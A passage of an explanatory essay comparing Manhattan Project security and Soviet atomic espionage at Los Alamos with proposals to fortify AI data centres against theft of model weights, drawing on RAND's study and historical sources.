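# Does physical fortification stop state espionage? From Los Alamos to today's AI labs

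## The question, and the ways secrets leave a guarded site

Los Alamos, in northern New Mexico, was the laboratory where the United States designed and built its first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army ran the site as a military post. According to *Scientists and Security*, an official Department of Energy history, soldiers guarded the gates, two lines of fencing enclosed the technical buildings and, from December 1943, censors read the residents' mail. Several people who worked behind those fences still spied for the Soviet Union. The historians Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, count at least four.

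Physical fortification means using fences, guards, thick walls, burial or isolation to keep people or weapons out of a site. Governments have long used it to protect their most critical secrets, and some Americans now propose it for artificial intelligence. An AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, most need protecting because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes one version of the proposal, in which the weights would sit in "fortress-like data centers". Whether such a building would stop a foreign intelligence service is partly a question about computers and partly a historical one, since states have been stealing from fenced sites for more than eighty years.

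### Keeping secrets in, keeping attackers out

A strong site can keep secrets in and keep attackers or weapons out, and these two purposes are easy to confuse. Secrets are kept in mainly by perimeter security, which controls who and what crosses the site's boundary through badges, searches and bans on phones. Hardening against attack means building a site to survive bombs, missiles or sabotage. A data centre under fifty metres of rock could still lose all its secrets through one administrator's account, while a laboratory in an ordinary office block might keep its secrets very well but have no protection against a missile.

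Security specialists make much the same distinction between theft and sabotage. The American research organisation RAND (2024) graded the protection of model weights in five security levels, but its study covered only theft. It left out integrity (keeping a model unaltered) and availability (keeping it running). Sabotage threatens both, and a measure that stops thieves may not protect either.

But the same construction can serve both purposes. Tschirhart and Stockton explain the thick walls of secure government buildings, and the burial of some of them, as protection against eavesdropping. Those walls would also absorb some of the force of a blast, and a rival cannot tell from satellite photographs which purpose the builders had in mind. This has become a political matter because some strategists want AI sites to remain vulnerable to sabotage by rivals. They rely on the theory of Mutual Assured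 AI Malfunction (MAIM), which holds that states able to wreck each other's AI projects will deter each other. To anyone who takes that view, a site fortified against theft may look like an attempt to become immune to sabotage.

### Barriers other than walls

Many of the barriers around a secret are not physical. A clearance is official permission to see secret material, which a government grants after checking a person's background. The government judges from the person's past whether they can be trusted in future, and it is sometimes wrong. Compartmentalisation limits the damage when that happens by giving each worker only the information their job requires. Counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, goes on alongside both.

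Compartmentalisation can greatly reduce the number of people able to give away important secrets. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the number of people in the wartime American, British and Canadian atomic projects at about 200,000. The committee thought only a few hundred of them could have given the Soviet Union wide-ranging, vital information. This was partly because of compartmentalisation and partly because the average employee lacked the scientific training to understand the main secrets, let alone explain them.

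An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world, is the closest thing computers have to a fence. Data still has to get in and out, so someone copies it to a removable device such as a USB drive and carries it across by hand, according to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*. Because the data then passes through a doorway instead of a cable, guards can help protect it.

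The US government handles highly classified material in rooms or buildings called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, or SCIFs, which combine most of these measures. In Tschirhart and Stockton's description, armed guards control entry, the computers have no outside connection, and few people can enter more than one working area. In some zones nobody may carry a phone, camera or fitness tracker.

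### Five routes out

Secrets leave guarded sites by five main routes, and fences bear on them very unequally.

| Route | How the secret leaves | What fences and guards can do |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | A person with authorised access carries it out, tells it to someone, or helps another person take it | Searches may catch papers and drives; nothing stops memory |
| Network intrusion | An outsider copies it over a computer connection, often with a stolen password or through a software flaw | Very little, unless the site also has an air gap |
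| Tampered equipment and side channels | A device arrives with a hidden weakness, or a machine's power use or radio emissions reveal what it is doing | Distance and shielding weaken emissions; a gate guard will usually wave through a normal-looking delivery |
| Break-in | An intruder enters by stealth or force | A great deal |
| Public product | A customer learns it from something that anyone can use | Nothing |

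RAND used a more detailed list of 38 methods for stealing weights, grouped into nine categories. Seven involve unauthorised physical access, ranging from planting a portable device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Most of the others don't require the thief to get past a guard. This proportion doesn't measure risk, however, because a method that hackers use every day counts the same as one that experts only expect to see soon.

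Real operations combine these routes. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. If a bribed cleaner plugs one in, the theft involves an insider, tampered equipment and then a network. The step that matters for judging walls is the one that first got the thief past them, which here was the cleaner's pass. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible physical intrusion, side channels and tampering with suppliers are. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger, and that this danger extends well beyond bribery and blackmail into the more technical methods.

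Public products were hardly a route for stealing the atomic bomb's secrets, because nobody could buy a bomb. But anyone with an account can question an AI model that is on sale. They can then partly copy its abilities by training a weaker model on its answers, a method called distillation, without going near the data centre. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, told Tschirhart and Stockton in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be certain that outsiders could not extract its secrets.

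### Why the kind of secret matters

How well physical barriers protect a secret depends heavily on how much material a spy has to take out. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, testified in 1951 that a packet he had written for Soviet intelligence came to about twelve pages, according to the transcript on Famous Trials. It contained a sketch of the bomb, an explanation of it, some scientists' names and a list of possible recruits. He also redrew from memory, for the prosecution, a sketch of bomb components that he had given to a courier five years earlier. Greenglass later admitted that he had lied about other matters at that trial, so his testimony is weak evidence by itself. But the point hardly depends on him, because a person can remember the main features of a design, and a search at the gate can't detect what someone remembers.

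The value of stolen information also depends on who supplies it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy judged that Greenglass's sketches were worth little compared with the figures and scientific commentary from the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A scientist who defects takes that kind of understanding with him. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist, had worked on reactors in Canada and then at Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory. He disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950, and a better fence at Harwell would not have stopped him. The committee had no proof that he had ever passed on a document, but thought this made little difference, because Moscow now had a "human storehouse of knowledge" and a first-rate scientist to go on using it.

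Model weights are easier to protect in a guarded room than the bomb's design was. Nobody can memorise them. RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expects them to grow, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Size alone is weak protection, because a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket and, as Tschirhart and Stockton point out, copying the files is trivial for a person with unrestricted access. But guards can search for a drive. RAND adds that most work with a model does not require free access to read the full weights, so a company can keep them behind interfaces that resist copying and let very few people bypass those interfaces.

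Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are harder to guard than its weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. RAND left them out of its study partly for this reason. A model's architecture, meaning its structure before training begins, contains much less information than the weights. An engineer can memorize it, and far more people need to know it for their jobs. Even a company that kept its weights secure could lose its methods when a researcher changed employer.

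Stealing an AI model's weights also brings a thief closer to a finished product than stealing a bomb design did. A state with a stolen bomb design still had to produce uranium or plutonium in quantity, an enormous industrial task, although the spies helped with that as well. The Joint Committee estimated that the four betrayers it examined had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. A thief with a model's weights skips nearly all the work. RAND names only two further requirements, the computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when RAND was writing, reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than a cent for roughly a thousand words.

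### Reading a record of failures

Almost everything the public knows about espionage comes from spies who were eventually exposed, so the known cases are a poor sample. In 1944 an internal history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that included Los Alamos, recorded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from foreign spies. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, drew attention to that page when the government declassified it. The claim was wrong. By 1951 the Joint Committee could name two Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Decoded Soviet cables made a third public in 1995, and Klehr and Haynes identified a fourth from FBI files in 2019. The laboratory now accepts all four, as Gibson (2025) reports in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*. Anyone who judged the site's security from the known cases before 2019 would have overrated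 it, and that may still be true today.

The record of present-day cases probably has the same bias. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, but it is plausible, and the share of thefts that stay hidden probably differs among the five routes. A human spy has a courier, a handler and perhaps a relative who may talk. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a receiver that picks up stray radio emissions may leave no trace. Insiders may therefore make up a larger share of known thefts than of all thefts.

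The known cases don't prove that fortification was useless either, because successful deterrence leaves almost no evidence. If a Soviet officer ever considered sending a burglar to Los Alamos and dropped the idea because of the guards, the guards' logs would contain no trace of it. A good fence may also push spies towards other routes, leaving mostly insider thefts among the known cases. The Joint Committee observed that none of the drastic damage came from men who had broken in by force, and that Soviet intelligence had largely ignored ordinary employees in favour of a few well-placed insiders. The wartime cases fit two explanations. The guards may have made burglary hopeless, or a physicist who could explain the drawings may always have been worth more than a burglar, in which case Moscow would have recruited one at an unfenced laboratory too.

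The committee concluded that "personnel security is primary" and that physical barriers, "however important", are secondary. That fairly describes where the known losses came from. Insider theft shows that the barriers at Los Alamos were not enough, but without an unfenced version of the site for comparison, the committee could not determine how much more would have been lost without them.

Better evidence has to come from the services that stole the secrets, and a little of it exists. Klehr and Haynes quote notes from Soviet intelligence archives on a 1947 message from Moscow to its officers in the United States. Moscow complained that it had fewer opportunities to learn about the bomb because three agents who had worked at Los Alamos had moved to other jobs. It wanted its officers to find out whether one of the three, now apparently at university, could get back into the laboratory. Moscow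 would have had less need for an agent on the staff if it had had an easy way to get past the fence.

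## How the Manhattan Project guarded its sites, 1942–1945

Secrecy was one of the main reasons the US Army took over the American atomic programme in 1942. The programme's leaders believed that no other organisation could enforce security so well in wartime, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history. They wanted Germany and Japan to know nothing of the work, partly to avoid prompting Germany to speed up its own work and partly to make the bomb a complete surprise.

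The Manhattan District, the Army engineering command that ran the project, built three large sites. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, those at Hanford in Washington state produced plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos designed the bombs. Much research stayed in university laboratories, notably the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.

### Distance, fences and guards

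The Army chose Los Alamos largely because it was hard to reach. Truslow (1973), in *Manhattan District History*, calls isolation perhaps the first requirement for what was to be the project's most secret site. The planners wanted few inhabitants within a hundred miles, and they wanted the site far from any coast because an enemy attack still seemed possible. The mesa they picked, a flat-topped hill some 16 miles from the nearest town, had an entrance that guards could easily control. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, add that staff who lived far from everyone they knew would have fewer chances to let secrets slip to friends and colleagues.

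A woven-wire fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the Technical Area, where the laboratories stood, and 159 floodlights lit the ground around it. Solid board fences hid two outlying sites. The Army also fitted the inner fence with an alarm meant to alert a sentry when an intruder shook the wire. According to Truslow, strong winds set it off so often that the guards stopped using it after January 1945 and later took it down.

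The military police detachment at Los Alamos grew from 196 men in April 1943 to a wartime peak of 486, according to the Department of Energy's *Military Police*. During 1943 half of the guards on duty worked inside the Technical Area, partly because the fence around it was unfinished. Once the fence was complete, they could enter only to escort visitors, because they had no clearances. From then on the armed guards watched the boundary and saw very little of what the staff did inside it.

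The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes barbed wire and round-the-clock checkpoints at Oak Ridge and Hanford too. But although both were much bigger undertakings than Los Alamos, each received only one company of military police, usually between 62 and 190 soldiers, and not until July 1944. Civilians did some of the guarding at Oak Ridge.

### Passes, mail and travel

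Everyone at Los Alamos carried a pass and wore a badge whose colour showed where the wearer could go. Anyone entering an outlying test site also had to have their name and badge number on that site's list. Senior scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the project's aim was an atomic bomb. Most other workers wore red or blue badges and knew only their own part of the job.

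The Army also tried to hide who worked at Los Alamos and what it bought. New Mexico agreed to issue driving licences and accept income tax forms under numbers instead of names. Suppliers sent goods to an office in Los Angeles, which forwarded them, because anyone who knew what the laboratory was buying might have worked out what it was making and how far it had got.

In 1943 a rumour spread through the laboratory that someone was secretly opening letters. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, ordered an investigation, which found no secret censorship. By then many of the staff preferred open censorship to suspicion and asked for it, and the Army began censoring mail in December. Security officers also reviewed every telegram and listened to some long-distance telephone calls. Hawkins and colleagues credit the censors with discouraging careless remarks.

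The staff disliked the travel rules most. For about a year and a half they could not leave a small local area or meet outside acquaintances, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. Army intelligence men in the surrounding towns helped enforce these rules, which the Army relaxed in the autumn of 1944. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Soviet spying at Los Alamos was most productive in late 1944 and early 1945. This timing is weak evidence that relaxing the rules helped the spies, because the bomb's design came together in the same months and there was most to steal then.

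The project's security staff eventually checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for items that might reveal the work. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of materials that included uranium and plutonium. Compliance was voluntary and mostly good. Near Hanford, where the Army had moved many people off their land, the censors let local newspapers report the dispute because they thought total silence would attract more attention.

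### Compartmentalisation, and the exception at Los Alamos

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". Under the District's rules, employees worked where possible in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. Army officers also split up the blueprints for production plants, and plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were producing. Congress knew almost nothing about the project until 1944, when officials needed at least $600 million for the coming year and briefed seven leading members.

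Many scientists thought compartmentalisation did real damage. The physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that it had hidden the feasibility of producing enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that the United States could otherwise have had the material eighteen months earlier. If he was right, the policy set the United States back by about the minimum time that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought espionage had saved the Soviet Union. Neither estimate is solid, and Szilard was among the policy's fiercest critics. Groves disagreed with the critics and thought people worked faster when they kept to their own tasks. James Franck, another physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but said that the policy had wasted talent and precious time.

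The scientists at Los Alamos won an exemption from compartmentalisation. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the laboratory had to solve unforeseeable problems by the time the other sites had made enough nuclear explosive, so physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to work closely together. Many of the people the laboratory hoped to recruit had also seen compartmentalisation in other war work and strongly opposed it. The Army still needed some form of control, so it agreed that the scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory if they accepted tighter restrictions on contact with the outside world. This bargain was one reason for choosing such a remote site.

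J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, took charge of security inside the Technical Area. By June 1943 he had settled rules that let staff read secret papers if this would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. He put no formal limits on conversation, and he held a weekly colloquium at which scientists heard about one another's problems. Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians, and Groves barred discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge. According to the Department of Energy, patrols collected about thirty unsecured documents a week, mostly ones that scientists had forgotten to lock up.

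The laboratory had weakened compartmentalisation, the one barrier that limits what an insider can learn, and had accepted in return barriers that mainly stop outsiders. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the two physicists who spied there, both belonged to the scientific staff for whom the colloquium was meant. David Greenglass, the machinist whose sketches the Joint Committee considered much less valuable, was not a scientist, and the rule would have kept him out. That comparison favours compartmentalisation, although Greenglass's lack of scientific training could explain the difference just as well. Even so, the bargain was not necessarily a mistake, because the scientists may have been right that a divided laboratory would have missed its deadline.

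### The search for spies

The Army gave the job of finding spies among the staff to a separate organisation, and took nearly two years to settle its form. In 1942 the head of Army intelligence assigned counterintelligence for the project to Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life. Lansdale visited the Army's regional commands and had each choose an officer to report to him rather than to the local commander. His group worked in the Pentagon under the vague name Investigation Review Branch, and in practice it answered to Groves.

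From February 1943 Captain Horace Calvert ran a second unit within the Manhattan District, and in July he also took over the section that protected plants, personnel and documents. The District eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices, from New York to Pasadena. The officer in each usually handled local security as well as investigations. The War Department decided to hand domestic counterintelligence to the regional commands from January 1944. Groves feared losing control of the work and the files on individuals, so he moved Lansdale's unit into the District and made Lansdale his special assistant.

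Lieutenant Colonel William Parsons replaced Calvert in February 1944, when Groves sent Calvert to London. Parsons staffed the enlarged organisation with 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the War Department's counterintelligence pool. Los Alamos alone had about three times that many military police at its peak, while these men covered a project spread across the country. The gap was smaller than these figures suggest because Parsons also had many civilian recruits.

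In 1943, as suspected espionage cases increased, Groves had agents work under cover in offices, laboratories and plants. Others followed suspects, using hidden recorders and special cameras. Aftergood quotes the official history's account of one agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years and another who started as a bellhop and became bell captain within a few months. Agents also served as bodyguards to Oppenheimer and other leading scientists. An officer who distrusted Oppenheimer had proposed that his bodyguards also watch him.

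These methods exposed espionage at Berkeley and Chicago. By early 1943 investigators knew that employees of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory were passing information to members of the Communist Party, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could into harmless posts where it could watch them. In Chicago, the FBI did not discover a Soviet agent's contacts at the Metallurgical Laboratory until April 1944, after he had obtained considerable technical information. Both rings depended on party members or Soviet officials, whom investigators could follow around an American city. Investigators uncovered nothing comparable at Los Alamos during the war, although it had the most elaborate physical protection of any site.

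### Fifteen hundred leaks

FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the totals in the project's official history. Counterintelligence agents handled:

- more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people
- about 100 cases of suspected espionage
- about 200 cases of suspected sabotage
- more than 1,000 general investigations of "subversive" activity

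Most of the leaks were accidents. Agents usually traced them to an employee who had been careless or did not know the rules, and who was usually reprimanded and warned about the Espionage Act. Some cases did not involve the staff. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which they compared unfavourably with the power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless.

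These totals count suspected cases, but a *New York Times* report reproduced in Batvinis (2014), *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, described them as 100 "confirmed" espionage cases and 200 acts of sabotage. The National Counterintelligence Center found no definite wartime sabotage by enemy agents. In one of the more alarming cases, someone had driven nails into vital electric cables at Oak Ridge, and the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. The enemy did interrupt production once, by luck, when a Japanese balloon bomb drifted into a power line serving Hanford in March 1945 and briefly shut down its three reactors. The bombs it carried did not explode. Neither a fence around the plant nor better control of secrets would have prevented the shutdown.

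### Speed before caution

Groves put finishing the bomb ahead of achieving the greatest possible security. Security decisions, including clearances, had to serve that goal, and in his words, "Speed of accomplishment was paramount." Trained scientists were scarce, so project leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what that person could contribute. Clearance was also slow. In September 1943, Los Alamos began to supplement the formal checks, where necessary, by having laboratory members vouch for one another's loyalty.

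Oppenheimer was the most important case. He had given money to causes that the Communist Party supported, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been members. Groves knew this, and knew that Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance, when he chose him as director in February 1943. On 29 June Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating Soviet espionage at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer might still have links to the party. Pash gave replacing Oppenheimer as soon as possible as one option, but he preferred that Groves confront him with what the government knew, on the theory that a man with such a reputation at stake would cooperate.

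In July Groves ordered that Oppenheimer receive his clearance "without delay", whatever the files contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". The security staff still objected, and in the 1954 *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves recalled them reporting that they "could not and would not clear him".

Within weeks Oppenheimer gave his doubters more cause for concern by telling Pash that a friend had been acting as a go-between for Soviet representatives and some of the Berkeley staff. He refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. Even so, he is not among the four men whom historians have since identified as Soviet spies at Los Alamos. The investigators had concentrated on a man with a conspicuous political past, while the actual spies attracted far less attention. This evidence suggests that Groves judged Oppenheimer more accurately than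 his own security officers did, but his rule gave him no protection against a valuable scientist who was a spy.

Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared the nineteen members of the British Mission at Los Alamos, without a full American investigation of each one. Repeating the checks would have taken time and offended an ally after months of difficult negotiation over how much the two countries would share. But relying on Britain's assurance meant that security at the Americans' most secret site depended on how well Britain had investigated each member.

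Fuchs, a refugee from Germany, came to the project under this arrangement. The Americans investigated scientists who had recently arrived from abroad more thoroughly, especially those from Axis-controlled territory, so he might have faced closer questioning if they had hired him directly. That may not have kept him out. His theoretical work had already reached Oppenheimer's group by the summer of 1942, and Groves had shown that he would clear someone he needed despite an adverse report.

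### The expected enemy, and the official verdict

The Army built its security system to guard against Germany and, to a lesser extent, Japan. Background checks screened for criminal records and ties to Axis sympathisers. Project leaders expected a vigorous German espionage campaign but found no evidence of one. The *New York Times* report mentions five German spies, who were caught before they could steal any atomic secrets.

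That report also describes a "huge blind spot" about the Soviet Union, which goes too far. Army and FBI agents were investigating Soviet spying at Berkeley by February 1943, and Pash suspected Oppenheimer solely because of the Soviet connection. The agents knew that Moscow was trying to spy but missed its success at Los Alamos, where the scientists had the fullest access to the bomb's design.

The official history wrongly maintained that no substantial information had got out, and described the project as "more drastically guarded" than any other highly secret war development. Aftergood dates this account to 1944, but the *New York Times* gives December 1945 for the security volume. The later date is more likely because Groves commissioned the history only in late 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, and the volume's figures run into 1945. Fuchs had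 by then given Soviet intelligence much of what he knew about the bomb.

From inside the organisation, the Manhattan Project's security looked like a success. Its staff had traced many leaks, corrected many violations and broken up two university spy rings, and no sabotage had been proven. But this record included only what the staff had managed to detect. A physicist with the right badge, who learned the design at meetings he was entitled to attend and carried it out in his head, set off no alarm and left no document for a patrol to find. The guards' records would have looked the same whether he was loyal or not. Groves's officers had no second source, such as an informant in Moscow or readable Soviet cables, to check those records against, so they could not tell that their defences had failed.

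## How the bomb's secrets reached Moscow, 1943–1950

At least five Soviet sources worked inside the Manhattan Project's fences, so Soviet intelligence did not need to get anyone past them. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer worked at Los Alamos, and George Koval worked at Oak Ridge. Getting their information to Soviet officers in New York, and from there to Moscow, was harder. To carry it to New York, the Soviet services relied largely on American Communists and sympathisers, who could travel without attracting much attention.

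### Klaus Fuchs and his courier

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student, fled to Britain after the Nazis took power and became known there as a theoretical physicist. In May 1941 Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, invited him to join the British bomb project. Fuchs volunteered to spy. In the part of his confession printed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he said that he decided to inform Russia when he learned the purpose of the work, and made contact through a member of the Communist Party. The Army later admitted him to the American project because Britain vouched for him.

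From late 1943 until August 1944, Fuchs worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the method of enriching uranium that Oak Ridge came to rely on. He then joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. The division's head, Hans Bethe, said after the arrest that Fuchs "knew everything we did".

Fuchs gave Moscow figures on gaseous diffusion and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, singles out Fuchs's information about premature detonation. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, releasing neutrons that would set off a bomb too early if its parts came together slowly. Los Alamos solved this with implosion, in which high explosives around the core squeeze it very fast. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so the problem was completely new to them.

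The historian Jon Hunner considers the plans that Fuchs handed over in Santa Fe in June 1945 the most damaging information to leave Los Alamos. Fuchs's courier was Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist who had been passing American industrial secrets to Soviet officers since the mid-1930s. Gold later described his journey to the FBI, and Hunner describes the meeting in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*. Together they give this sequence:

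1. Gold travelled by train to Albuquerque and then by bus to Santa Fe.
2. On a Saturday afternoon Fuchs drove his own car from Los Alamos to Santa Fe and picked Gold up.
3. They went to the Castillo Street Bridge, where Fuchs opened his briefcase, took out plans for the plutonium bomb and gave them to Gold.
4. Gold took a bus back to Albuquerque the same day and slept in the hallway of a rooming house, among other travellers who had failed to find a hotel room. He also collected papers from Greenglass on this trip.
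5. He returned east by train and gave the papers to a Soviet officer whom he knew as "John". This was Anatoli Yatskov, who worked in New York as a vice consul under the name Yakovlev.
6. The plans went to Moscow in a diplomatic pouch.

Fuchs crossed a guarded boundary only once on this route, as a member of staff going into town. Such trips were common. The physicist Richard Feynman went to Albuquerque nearly every week to see his wife.

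Fuchs kept spying after he returned to Britain in June 1946. In 1948 he passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which scientists had discussed at a Los Alamos conference two years earlier. The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr calls this material "essentially useless" in *The Project Y Spies* (Carr, 2020). That may be true of the design, but according to Holloway, the Soviet leadership responded by setting up two groups to study hydrogen bombs.

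### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and reached Los Alamos in January 1944, where he worked on experiments for the plutonium bomb. Like Fuchs, he volunteered to spy. That October, while on leave in New York, he visited the American Communist Party's office. He eventually met Sergey Kurnakov, who wrote for a Soviet paper, and gave him a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic science of implosion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014). Carr notes that Soviet intelligence was at first highly suspicious of Hall.

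Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard, became Hall's courier. They arranged meetings through coded references to Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*, and in December 1944 Hall delivered an update on the plutonium bomb. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* also describes how another courier, Lona Cohen, narrowly escaped capture in August 1945. She met Hall in Albuquerque, hid his sketch and documents under the tissues in a tissue box, and then found agents questioning and searching train passengers. She pretended to have lost her ticket and to have forgotten the box, which the police handed to her in the confusion.

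The public did not learn that Hall was a spy until 1995, and Russian intelligence may have helped conceal it. In the early 1990s, former KGB officers published memoirs describing an unidentified Los Alamos spy called "Perseus", whose biography did not match Hall's. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Perseus never existed and that the story was disinformation to protect Hall, who was still alive.

### Three soldiers

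Greenglass, Seborer and Koval all belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit that supplied the project with technically trained soldiers. The Army assigned all three to work behind the fences, and none of them chose his posting.

Greenglass arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked in a machine shop on moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeezed the plutonium core. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him in November. Because of compartmentalisation, Greenglass did not know he was helping to build an atomic bomb until his wife, who had heard it from the Soviet network in New York, told him. He gave sketches and notes to Rosenberg and Gold. Klehr and Haynes say he also supplied a physical sample of part of the bomb's triggering mechanism, which would mean the guards at Los Alamos missed an object as well as papers.

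Seborer, who had studied electrical engineering, came from a New York family with many Communist connections. He worked first at Oak Ridge and moved to Los Alamos in December 1944. There he joined a group developing the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators, and he helped prepare for Trinity, the first atomic test. A lawyer named Isidore Needleman connected him and his brothers with Soviet intelligence. Needleman worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, and had gone to university with the eldest brother.

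There is good evidence that Seborer spied, but very poor evidence of what he passed. In 1955 Needleman wrote on a piece of paper, which he then burned, that Seborer had "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb". The friend who read it was secretly an FBI informant. But in a 1947 message about the agents who had left Los Alamos, Moscow wrote that the group to which Seborer almost certainly belonged had "hardly been used". Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may earlier have supplied the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, through the same lawyer, but they call their evidence circumstantial. They also think that his 1964 Order of the Red Star shows that his contribution mattered, though Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, calls the award fairly common.

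Koval was an agent before the project began. He was born in Iowa and moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932. The GRU recruited and trained him there, then sent him to New York in 1939. The Army drafted him and, in August 1944, posted him to Oak Ridge as a health physics officer with top-secret clearance. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he passed information about the plants to a contact code-named "Faraday". In June 1945 he moved to Dayton, Ohio, where he obtained information about the initiator, the polonium device that started the bomb's chain reaction.

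The value of Koval's information is hard to judge. In 2007 Vladimir Putin awarded him a posthumous medal and acknowledged his part in the Soviet bomb, but a medal citation is weak evidence of what a spy delivered sixty years earlier. In 1944 investigators secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on Oak Ridge experiments. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from either Koval or Seborer, since both had worked at Oak Ridge.

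### What exposed them

In the published record, no gate guard, search or mail censor caught any of the five. The train search that Lona Cohen got through came closest, and it took place well outside Los Alamos.

A search did succeed against another Soviet source, because investigators already suspected him. The FBI and Army Intelligence had identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, as a spy and were watching Adams, his controller, as Klehr and Haynes describe in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. The Army discovered that Hiskey held an old reserve commission, and in April 1944 it called him up and sent him to the Yukon. Security officers searched his belongings there and found a notebook about components of the bomb.

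Hiskey still had time to find a possible replacement. He persuaded a colleague, John Chapin, to meet Adams, who would identify himself by showing a key that belonged to Chapin. Chapin went to the meeting but testified that he had lost his nerve and revealed nothing.

The first big break against the wider Soviet network came in 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with secret papers. The papers exposed Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Canadian project who had given a Soviet officer samples of uranium, but they did not lead to the arrest of any of the five. Another hint came in 1947, when, according to the *New York Times*, the American diplomat Bernard Baruch told Congress that Soviet delegates at the United Nations had used phrases and asked questions that seemed to depend on secret information.

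Venona, the American effort to read coded Soviet cables, finally exposed Fuchs. The cables used one-time pads, lists of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if each list is used only once, but Soviet clerks had reused some of the lists. The Army began the work in 1943, Meredith Gardner first broke into the code in December 1946, and investigators then had to match code names to real people. The Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950) recorded that the FBI and British intelligence identified Fuchs in August 1949 from messages sent between June and November 1944.

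Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and described his courier to the FBI. Agents traced the courier, Gold, and found a map of Santa Fe in his home. He then told them everything. Gold identified Greenglass, who implicated Julius Rosenberg. In August 1950 AFSA wrote that the FBI had identified and arrested "all major figures" in the Soviet ring that had obtained atomic information. Hall, then studying in Chicago, was still free, as were Seborer and Koval.

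Decrypted messages had also revealed Hall's name, but the government did not want to disclose in court that it could read Soviet cables. Gold could not identify him, because Hall had used other couriers. The FBI questioned Hall in March 1951 and let him go. It learned about Seborer only in 1954 and 1955, from Jack Childs, an informant in the American Communist Party. By then Seborer was living in the Soviet bloc, and a full investigation might have exposed Childs.

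| Spy | How he became a spy | Barrier he passed | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Volunteered in Britain | British vetting, which the Army accepted | Venona in 1949, then his confession |
| Hall | Volunteered in October 1944 | Selection as a scientist | Venona; public knowledge from 1995 |
| Greenglass | His brother-in-law recruited him | Army posting to Los Alamos | Gold's confession in 1950 |
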